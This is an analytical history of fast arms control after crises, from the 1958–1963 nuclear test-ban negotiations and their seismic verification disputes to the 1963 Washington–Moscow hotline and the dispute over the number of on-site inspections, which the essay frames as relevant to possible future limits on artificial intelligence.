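# Arms control agreements made quickly after crises, from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to artificial intelligence

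## What counts as fast arms control

In arms control, rival states limit their weapons, or how they test, deploy and use them, to make war less likely or less destructive. Modern arms control developed around nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and most of its agreements took years to negotiate, but a few quickly followed a crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following August they had agreed on an emergency communications link and, together with Britain, had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Within weeks of a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the American and Soviet presidents announced large cuts in their shorter-range nuclear weapons. These cases are relevant to the current question of whether a crisis involving artificial intelligence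 could push governments into binding limits as quickly.

How quickly these agreements were made depends on what counts as arms control and on the starting date used. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation, counts only treaties, meaning legally binding agreements between states that limit the production, deployment or use of a particular weapon, or other behaviour connected with it. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, also includes looser arrangements, such as dialogues on strategic stability. The broad definition is better for a study of speed because the narrow one excludes both the 1963 communications link and the 1991 cuts.

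### The forms an agreement can take

A treaty is the most formal kind of arms control agreement. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and each state then ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding under its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) describes treaties as the most stable form of arms control, because states find them comparatively difficult to leave, but also the most difficult to achieve. Ratification was difficult even in the decades when Washington and Moscow kept arms control separate from their other disputes.

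An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but it does not need the Senate's advice and consent (Mulligan 2018, *International Law and Agreements*). There are two main kinds. In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress approve the deal by ordinary majority, before or after it is negotiated. In a sole executive agreement, the president acts without either house, though the extent of this power is controversial, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. Presidents use executive agreements much more often than treaties. The State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989, according to the ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

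Even in a hurry, a president normally needs a vote in Congress to make a binding promise to limit American weapons. A provision that dates from 1961, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prohibits using any act of Congress to oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. The 1972 agreement that capped American and Soviet long-range missile launchers was an executive agreement, and it still needed a majority in both houses.

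A political declaration ranks below these. It is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The best-known example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement at their 1985 summit that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Declarations like this can be made quickly because no legislature has to approve them. Fella and colleagues argue that they can still have practical effects, and trace the beginnings of the 1987 treaty against intermediate-range missiles to the 1985 summit.

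The term "confidence-building measure" describes what an agreement does, whatever its legal standing. It covers arrangements that improve communication or openness between rivals without limiting what either may build. The standard example is the American–Soviet hotline, for which neither side gave up any missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), the two governments set it up in a memorandum of understanding signed on 20 June 1963, which provided for teletype machines at both ends and two circuits between them.

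The last form has no common text. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines unilateral initiatives as steps that one state, or a group of states, takes to reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. If the state publicly invites its rival to do the same, the step is a unilateral-reciprocal measure. Gorbachev tried one in 1985. On 10 June he wrote to Reagan proposing a halt to nuclear tests. On 28 July he declared that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also refrained. The halt began eight weeks after the letter and required no negotiation.

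That speed has considerable drawbacks. The rival may not respond, or may dismiss the offer as propaganda, and the state that made the promise can take it back. Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles has already lapsed, as Dmitry Stefanovich observes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill. Still, a measure without legal force can remove weapons, as the 1991 cuts did, and a legally binding treaty can leave arsenals unchanged. Anyone who calls an agreement fast should therefore specify whether its legal force or its military effect came quickly.

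### Where the time goes

An arms control treaty goes through a fairly regular series of steps. Someone proposes a measure, and officials and scientists work out definitions and ways of checking compliance. Governments then open formal negotiations, settle a text and sign it. Finally, legislatures approve the treaty and the parties carry it out. Bennett groups these steps into three phases. The first, initiation, ends when formal negotiations begin. The second, negotiation and production, ends when the parties adopt a text. The third covers everything after that.

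Most of the time spent making a treaty goes into initiation, before official talks begin. Drawing on 21 interviews with negotiators, diplomats and other experts, and on a closer look at ten treaties, Bennett found that substantial technical and legal work usually precedes official talks by years and sometimes by decades. For much of that period, a proposal exists, often in some detail, but the political situation prevents anyone from taking it up. Bennett also found that arms control treaties are nearly always reactions to a disaster or an imminent threat. Both findings need some caution because Bennett picked the ten treaties partly for their many ratifications and good record of compliance. The sample shows how successful treaties came about, but it is a weaker guide to whether early preparation sets them apart from failures. Many well-prepared proposals have never become treaties. For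 example, diplomats have tried for years to conclude a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and they still have no text.

In the negotiations themselves, the usual sticking point in nuclear arms control is verification, the methods each party uses to check that the others are keeping their word. One method is on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to look into a suspicious event or check a declared site. The alternative is national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching others from outside their territory, such as satellites, seismometers and air-sampling equipment. The choice greatly affects speed, because a government can operate its own seismometers without asking anyone but needs the other side's consent on who may inspect, how often, and who decides when a visit takes place.

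The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1962 show how long it can take to negotiate verification. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, attributes the length and difficulty of the talks largely to a continuing dispute over verification. The United States doubted that instruments alone could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake and wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. Explosions in the air, under water or in space posed no comparable problem, so the negotiators of 1963 could avoid the need for inspections by excluding underground tests from the ban.

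Bennett judges that treaties without a specific verification regime are far more likely to reach an agreed text, although several practitioners told him that such treaties may work less well in the long run. Intelligence agencies monitor compliance with or without a regime, but how confident their governments can be in the findings varies.

Delays can continue after a treaty is signed. The Kennedy administration had to campaign to get the 1963 treaty through the Senate, and it won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, by accepting their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. Negotiators finished the successor treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, in the 1990s, but the United States and other major powers had yet to ratify it when Burr and Montford wrote in 2003. Measuring speed only up to the signing would miss this difference between the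 two treaties.

### Shocks and windows

Political scientists who study how governments choose which problems to address use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that may prompt action on proposals that have waited for years. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a definable area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time.

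The term includes "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will have much effect. The oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy. How long to wait before calling an event a failure is partly a matter of convention. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft (Birkland, 2019), looks for effects in the two years after an event, but allows that some fade much sooner and others last longer.

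The Cuban Missile Crisis meets most of these conditions. It was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and it revealed a harm that everyone could imagine. The public learned of the missiles six days after President Kennedy did, which is close enough to count as simultaneous. The crisis fits the condition about a definable community badly, since a nuclear war would have spared few communities. Discussions of nuclear weapons usually give too little attention to the condition about public knowledge. A near-miss is an alert, false alarm or misreading that could have led to nuclear war but did not. Even an extremely dangerous near-miss may not count as a focusing event if governments keep it secret.

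Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention alone achieves so little. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The first consists of problems, including focusing events. The second consists of policies, the proposals that experts and officials develop and keep ready. The third is politics, which covers who holds office, what organised interests want, and the public mood. A new policy becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so someone must usually have worked out the solution beforehand. If officials have to design one from nothing, attention may have moved on before they finish.

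Later scholars found that this account covered only half of the process, because governments often take up a problem and then adopt nothing. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) describes a 2015 version of the theory that divides the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is linked to a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal needs enough political support to be adopted, so vetoes and party numbers matter.

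Kingdon's division between problem, proposal and politics fits 1963 well. The missile crisis renewed public fear of nuclear war and, according to Burr and Montford, increased both sides' interest in a test ban. A partial ban had already been proposed, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flatly rejected one until the late spring of 1963. Only after secret exchanges between the American, British and Soviet leaders could Kennedy announce, in a conciliatory speech in June, that new high-level talks would open in Moscow. The problem and the proposal had both existed for more than seven months before the politics allowed a decision. The theory fits treaties less closely, because Kingdon built it from interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, where only one political system has to be ready. A treaty needs two or more to be ready at the same time.

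### Two measures of speed

The theory suggests two measures. The time from shock to signature is the number of days between the focusing event and the signing or announcement of the agreement. The time from first proposal to signature runs from the first official proposal of the measure to the same end point. Popular accounts of 1963 often give the length of the final negotiation in Moscow instead. The possible counts for the Partial Test Ban Treaty are as follows.

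| Start of the count | End of the count | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow talks open, 15 July 1963 | Negotiators agree on the text, 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Missile crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Signature, 5 August 1963 | 281 days |
| United States first raises a partial ban, 1959 | Signature, 5 August 1963 | About four years |
| Geneva test-ban talks open, 31 October 1958 | Signature, 5 August 1963 | Four years and nine months |

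The ten days of talks in Moscow were only the last step in making the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That step is mainly a matter of will, and capable envoys can finish it in under two weeks if their leaders want a result. The earlier work took more than will. When the talks began, the envoys already knew that underground tests were the obstacle and that a treaty could leave them out.

The figure of 281 days supports a more modest claim, that a severe crisis can lead to a signed treaty in about nine months, which is still quick for arms control. But this assumes that the crisis had something to do with the treaty, and the figure leaves out what happened in between, including another failed attempt at a comprehensive ban, which would have covered underground tests as well. In April 1963, almost six months after the crisis, an observer could reasonably have said that it had produced nothing.

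Measured from the opening of the Geneva talks, the Partial Test Ban Treaty was slow, and the Cuban missile crisis came more than four fifths of the way through the negotiations. The practical lesson is then to have a workable proposal ready before a shock arrives, rather than to act boldly after one.

This measure also has weaknesses. Its starting point is debatable. The Soviet Union had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s, which would lengthen the interval, but the Geneva talks at first aimed at a comprehensive ban, so a strict count for the partial ban should begin in 1959. More seriously, the length of the interval doesn't distinguish useful preparation from deadlock, and the years before 1963 contained much of both. Scientists from East and West worked out together how well instruments could detect a test, and governments then spent years failing to agree on inspectors.

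Both measures are therefore needed to judge whether an agreement was fast. A fully fast agreement would take little time by either measure, which would require governments to conceive, negotiate and sign it after the shock. The 1963 treaty was not fast in this sense.

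## The test-ban talks before the missile crisis, 1958–1962

The envoys who met in Moscow in July 1963 had a prepared text, a draft agreement that existed before the crisis. The United States and Britain had presented it in Geneva on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. They would have preferred a comprehensive ban, but nearly four years of talks had not produced one.

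Fallout, the radioactive debris that wind carries from a nuclear explosion, led to public demand for a ban. The worst case was Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded in the South Pacific on 28 February 1954 (Greenwich time). Burr and Montford report that the testers expected a yield of eight megatons, equivalent to eight million tons of TNT, but got fifteen. The fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death.

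In September 1957 American scientists carried out the first nuclear explosion that kept all its radioactive products underground, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early technical talks, quotes the physicist then in charge of one laboratory's tests, who said the technique came from worries about fallout. His team had waited up to three weeks for a safe wind. Rainier made a partial ban conceivable, because a government could now avoid producing fallout and still develop weapons. It also made a comprehensive ban harder to verify, because a well-buried explosion releases no debris for other countries to sample.

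### What the scientists agreed in 1958

The United States wanted a working system of controls before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large test series, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study whether a ban could be monitored. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, then accepted the proposal.

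The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members easily agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because only seismic waves could reveal them, and the only data from an underground nuclear explosion came from the Rainier test. The accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was "first motion". An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. After an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. The method needs clear signals at several stations, so detecting smaller explosions requires a denser network.

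The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170 posts, and the conference adopted a version of his plan. According to Burr and Montford, the experts expected 170 posts to detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

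That left about 20 seismic events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, that nobody could classify from the records without sending an inspection team. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* puts the area a team would have to search at forty to eighty square miles. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would order an inspection. The Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member state.

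Eisenhower still considered the report good enough to act on. On 22 August he proposed negotiations starting on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union also refrained. All three nuclear powers tested heavily before then and stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

### The HARDTACK II error

The last American tests before the halt, a series called HARDTACK II, included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that based on the new data, the Geneva network would reach 90 percent identification only at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the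 Soviet Union and China.

These numbers depended on the seismic magnitude of an explosion of known yield. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, so lowering the estimated magnitude of a one-kiloton test even slightly adds thousands of earthquakes that resemble it. When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, the Americans fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton test, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year above the one-kiloton level. Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Americans now inferred 25,000, and the Soviet side eventually 3,000.

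Part of the gap came from a disagreement over which measurements to keep. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, layers deep in the Earth weaken the seismic waves. The Americans included readings from this "shadow zone", which lowered the average magnitude, while the Soviet scientists excluded them. Barth found that the experts divided by nationality on nearly every contested question, including the quality of the American seismographs.

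Later evidence went heavily against the American reading. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's 1959 figures with the values that seismologists came to accept.

| Quantity | 1959 testimony | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Magnitude down to which a dense network could reliably detect events | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
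| Explosive yield corresponding to magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kilotons | About 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |

All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was. The last was especially important because it meant a small explosion at the Soviet site would produce a much stronger signal than the same explosion in Nevada. By the early 1970s, seismologists estimated that approximately zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Burr and Montford add that Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the Air Force's earthquake counts, and that even some Air Force scientists had doubts. The work was so highly classified that several years passed before a re-evaluation found the mistake.

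The Americans had a better reason for caution. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more likely, but small British experiments supported the principle, and Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, defended it before the Soviet delegation. So even with a correct earthquake count, the two sides could still have argued about cheating.

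### The first partial offer

In light of the new data, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, argued on 30 January 1959 for banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the two sides had solved verification. McCone had opposed stopping tests at all, and his plan would have let his laboratories continue testing. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, rejected it as politically impossible. He said that if Washington retreated from a comprehensive ban, Moscow could break off the talks and leave the Americans with all the blame. In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also objected that any permitted testing would give a loophole to countries seeking nuclear weapons.

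In late March 1959 senior American officials agreed that if the Soviet Union insisted on a veto, the West should fall back on an atmospheric ban. On 13 April Eisenhower offered to prohibit tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, with further negotiations to widen the ban. Khrushchev refused, arguing that the United States would go on testing underground and in space.

In a letter of 15 May, however, he suggested a way around the veto. If the parties fixed the number of inspections in advance, the commission would not need to vote on each one. He gave no figure, but wrote that "no large number would be necessary." This concession shifted the dispute from principle to the number of inspections. It is unclear whether Eisenhower's offer prompted the concession.

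### The near-agreement of spring 1960

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that all three powers also observed a moratorium on the smaller tests. Burr and Montford treat this as a real narrowing of differences that left two questions for the leaders' Paris summit in May: the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections in each country.

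On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed, ending the chance of an early agreement. An agreement had still been some way off, and the leaders would have had to deal with most of the remaining disputes in Paris even if the plane had never flown. The American proposal implied about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and according to TIME the Soviet Union answered in August with three. The negotiators also disagreed about the control posts, and the Soviet side wanted no inspections while the first posts were being installed, which would probably have taken four years.

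A compromise between twenty inspections and three was hard to reach because the two sides had chosen their figures on different grounds. American officials meant theirs as a sample of the unidentified events large enough to deter cheating, while the Soviet government held that the number was a political choice. The American figure also rested on the inflated earthquake counts. By August 1962, new research indicated only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or above a year in the Soviet Union, fewer than the twenty inspections Washington had asked for.

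### The end of the moratorium

When the talks resumed under Kennedy in March 1961, neither side moved far. On 28 August the new American negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to drop the magnitude threshold in return for more inspections or control posts. Four days later, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. Moscow cited Berlin and the tests that France had been conducting since February 1960, but it had obviously been preparing the series for some time. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, on 30 October, with an estimated yield of 58 megatons. Kennedy ordered underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric ones the following April.

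Kennedy and Macmillan briefly revived the partial option that September by offering a ban on atmospheric tests without international controls, but Khrushchev turned it down. The US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that American officials then agreed not to repeat the offer, and not to accept it if Moscow made it.

On 28 November 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned on-site inspection and proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a moratorium on underground tests until the parties agreed on controls. Each state would rely on its own instruments. The three-power talks ended in January 1962 after 353 meetings. Dean later told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that took up the subject that March, that with this proposal the Soviet Union had thrown out many control articles the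 negotiators had already agreed on.

Tsarapkin defended the change by telling the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the Soviet Union had recently exploded a device underground without announcing it, and that the Americans had reported it almost the same day. But that test, in February 1962, had an estimated yield of 40 to 50 kilotons and took place in a region with few earthquakes, so it did not show that instruments could identify a small explosion among natural tremors. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, had warned in March 1961 that the existing American system could not identify underground explosions (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*).

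### The two drafts of August 1962

Fallout rose sharply worldwide after the tests of 1961 and 1962, and some scientists warned of radioactive iodine in milk. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two drafts and said they would sign either. The first banned all tests. Under it, a fifteen-member international commission would supervise seismic stations and certify which events remained unidentified. The other side could then demand inspections, up to an annual quota that the draft left blank. Dean said inspectors could travel in Soviet planes, with Soviet pilots and observers.

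The second, the United Kingdom and United States' *Draft treaty* (1962), was four pages long. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if the explosion spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory. Without the debris rule, a government could have covered a surface explosion with a little earth and called it an underground test. The draft provided for no inspectors or control organisation and did not restrict contained underground tests.

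Its withdrawal clause was more elaborate. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), Dean explained that a party could leave if it believed another party had broken the treaty, or if an outside or unidentified state had carried out a test that endangered the party's security. It would first have to request a conference of the parties and, if one met, give its reasons there. Dean thought such a treaty "would not take long to negotiate and put into effect".

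The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both drafts the same day, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. He objected to the familiar demand for inspectors in the comprehensive draft. In the meeting on 28 August, he argued that the partial draft would make underground tests legitimate by outlawing the other three kinds. He said the arms race would continue underground while the public believed that the danger had passed. He quoted a speech from eleven days earlier in which Dean had listed what small underground tests could achieve, from new tactical weapons to a pure fusion bomb.

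Kuznetsov had first charged on 27 August that a partial ban would legalise underground tests, and the British delegate, Joseph Godber, had replied before Kuznetsov spoke on the 28th. Godber argued, with an unfortunate analogy about finding husbands for three out of four unmarried mothers, that banning three kinds of test would not change the legal position of the fourth. This refuted the legal argument, but he had no comparable answer to the military one, which Kuznetsov had taken from the Americans' own case for inspections.

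By this time both sides had proposed treaties covering the same three environments, but they still disagreed about underground testing in the meantime. Moscow wanted a moratorium, and Dean refused because an earlier uninspected moratorium had collapsed in September 1961. Either government could therefore make a partial treaty possible by giving way on this point, without further scientific work or an agreement on inspections.

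The committee went into recess on 7 September without agreeing on either draft. The following July, Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to Moscow, insisted on presenting the draft for a partial ban to Khrushchev, according to an editorial note to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963).

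## The hotline agreement and the failed inspection bargain, October 1962 to June 1963

Shortly before the missile crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they were "within striking distance" of a partial test ban (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). He expected the negotiators to resume on 12 November and hoped for a treaty by 1 January 1963, but that date passed without one. By June, the two governments had agreed on a direct communications line, but their talks on a comprehensive test ban had failed over the number of inspections.

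### Messages during the crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). On 24 October Khrushchev condemned the American naval quarantine of Cuba as aggression. Three days later Kennedy offered to lift it, and to pledge publicly not to invade the island, if the Soviet Union removed its missiles.

The two leaders had no communication channel of their own. Even the State Department lacked a direct line to its embassy in Moscow. According to Realtime1960s, which retells news reports of the day, the department relied on commercial cable and radio and seldom telephoned. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines*, a study for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, quotes an account of messages "sometimes being delayed by many hours". The Arms Control Association also says direct communication between the two governments took hours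 before the hotline and minutes after it. These are rough figures, and they do not separate transmission time from the time needed for coding and translation.

Messages were unclear as well as slow. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. A faster line would have let them ask, but it could not have guaranteed a straight answer.

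### An old idea

Miller finds unsuccessful proposals for a direct link as early as 1958. In April 1961 the CIA's draft memorandum *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) described two uses for a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. If the United States received ambiguous warning of an attack, the president could explain his suspicions to Khrushchev and say that he was putting bombers in the air as a precaution, so that Khrushchev would see the alert as defensive. The president could gain nothing by asking whether an attack was under way. Either leader could also use the line to warn the other about a missile or bomber that had escaped control.

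The analysts also had serious doubts. An attacker would give the same assurances as an innocent party. Leaders in a crisis often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and a hotline would let one leader demand clarifications that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance aircraft flew near the Soviet Union. China, West Germany and France would probably dislike the arrangement.

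In 1962 both superpowers included better communications in their disarmament plans. The American outline of 18 April proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general, and Soviet amendments of 16 July asked for much the same. But according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, the Soviet measures were inseparable from a programme of general and complete disarmament. A week after the amendments, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy replied that he did not, and that the problem was "a difference of viewpoint" rather than communications.

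On 12 December 1962, 45 days after the crisis ended, the United States gave the Geneva disarmament committee a working paper on preventing war caused by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures, including a communications link between capitals, and the American delegation said governments could adopt them together or separately. The delegation wanted to reserve the link mainly for emergencies but saw no need to list those emergencies in advance.

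The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the agreement for the two governments on 20 June, 235 days after the crisis. About two thirds of that time passed before Moscow accepted, and the negotiators settled the text in the remaining 76 days. The agreement took fourteen months from first proposal to signature, counting from the American outline of April 1962, or about five years, counting from the ideas of 1958.

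### The text and the machines

In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the two governments agreed to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible" for use in an emergency. Each had to keep the part of the link on its territory running continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither government promised to use the link or reply to messages.

Under the agreement's annex, written messages went by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and took over if the cable failed. Both circuits could carry messages in both directions at once. Washington sent in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side gave the other, free of charge, four sets of teleprinter equipment for its own alphabet and a year's spare parts.

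The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* identifies the machine as the ETCRRM, which scrambled each message with random characters from a one-time punched tape. The receiver needed a matching tape to read the message. Each government prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave them to the other's embassy to send home.

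The Soviet Union paid to lease the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section in between. Each country paid for its own radio transmissions.

The Americans sent the first message over the finished hotline on 30 August 1963. It was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Moscow replied in Russian. According to Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*, Soviet sources said their terminal was in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office and that copies of messages would reach him wherever he was.

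The original hotline carried only text, and its American end was in the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association explains that the two countries preferred text because leaders on a telephone would have depended on hurried translation, while written messages gave them time to read carefully before answering. The red telephone on the president's desk is a myth, and milder forms of it persist in sources such as HISTORY.com's *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (2009), which calls the link a "direct phone line".

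Written messages could still raise tensions. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline. President Lyndon Johnson used it to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, but on 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis then, which is close to what the CIA's analysts had feared. Both governments still thought it worth keeping and have modernised it several times.

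### Why the hotline was easy

The hotline agreement required little of either government. It was a confidence-building measure that limited no weapons, so neither side's armed forces had a programme to defend against it. Verification was unnecessary because operators tested the line every day and would notice if it failed. The agreement took effect on the day of signature, without a Senate vote, and the American law of 1961 on arms limits did not apply. The main expenses were teleprinters, encoding equipment and rent on telegraph circuits. On the day of signature, Kennedy (1963) described the agreement as a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider measures would follow.

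The crisis gave both leaders a reason to want the link. Low cost cannot explain the timing, because the link would have cost just as little in July 1962, when Kennedy saw no need for it. The December working paper also helped by separating the link from general disarmament, so Moscow could accept it without settling anything else.

### Two or three inspections against eight to ten

On 19 December 1962, a week after that paper, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about nuclear testing. He argued that, with the Cuban crisis over, they could "solve a far simpler question", and he offered two or three on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union had refused all inspection since November 1961, so this was a concession on principle, although the number was no higher than it had offered in 1960.

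Khrushchev believed, or at least claimed, that he was accepting an American figure. He wrote that Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov in New York that the United States might settle for two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. The United States had already come down from a range of twelve to twenty, and Kennedy had hoped that Khrushchev would match this by going above two or three. Each leader therefore thought he had just made a concession and the other owed the next one.

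Dean and Kuznetsov had met twice, on 30 October and 7 November. Dean gave his version of the talks in a letter to William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Dean, 1963, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Foster gave the Geneva committee another version, which appears in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*.

| Account | 30 October 1962 | 7 November 1962 |
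|---|---|---|
| Soviet delegation | Dean suggested that two to four inspections would be acceptable | No separate claim |
| Dean's letter, February 1963 | Kuznetsov asked about two or three, and Dean refused | Kuznetsov read out a limit of two or three, and Dean asked for eight to ten |
| Foster's statement, March 1963 | Kuznetsov rejected all inspection, and Dean spoke of "a small number" | Kuznetsov rejected all inspection, and Dean mentioned eight to ten |

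In both American accounts, Dean named eight to ten inspections and no lower figure, but the accounts contradict each other about Kuznetsov. In Dean's version, the Soviet side had already mentioned two or three when he promised that the Americans would be reasonable. In Foster's version, Dean left "a small number" undefined for a week, and Soviet officials could have assumed a figure of their own. Either sequence could have led to an honest mistake, which Foster conceded was possible. Burr and Montford note that no American record of the October conversation exists, although the interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported Dean.

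Dean had blurred the American position before. When he landed in Geneva in July 1962, he reportedly suggested that detection stations inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary, and Washington corrected him the same day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In September, American scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private East–West meetings on arms control, signed a statement supporting "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that might reduce the need for foreign staff. Khrushchev mistook the statement for American consent. Kennedy answered that the signers had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist.

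Clearing up the misunderstanding did not close the gap, because the Americans had reasons for wanting more than three inspections. Their rule had been one inspection for every five unidentified events, and Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, had let them lower their demand to eight to ten. Dean also argued that a quota of two or three amounted to one in practice, because the inspecting side could never let itself run out, and once it had used one, the Soviet Union would dispute its right to the others.

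The one-in-five rule supported the American position less than the Americans supposed. By August 1962 their own research indicated 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or above. Inspecting one in five of these would mean two or three inspections a year, which is what Khrushchev offered. The best argument for a higher figure is that the new draft treaty also banned smaller explosions, and small earthquakes are much more common.

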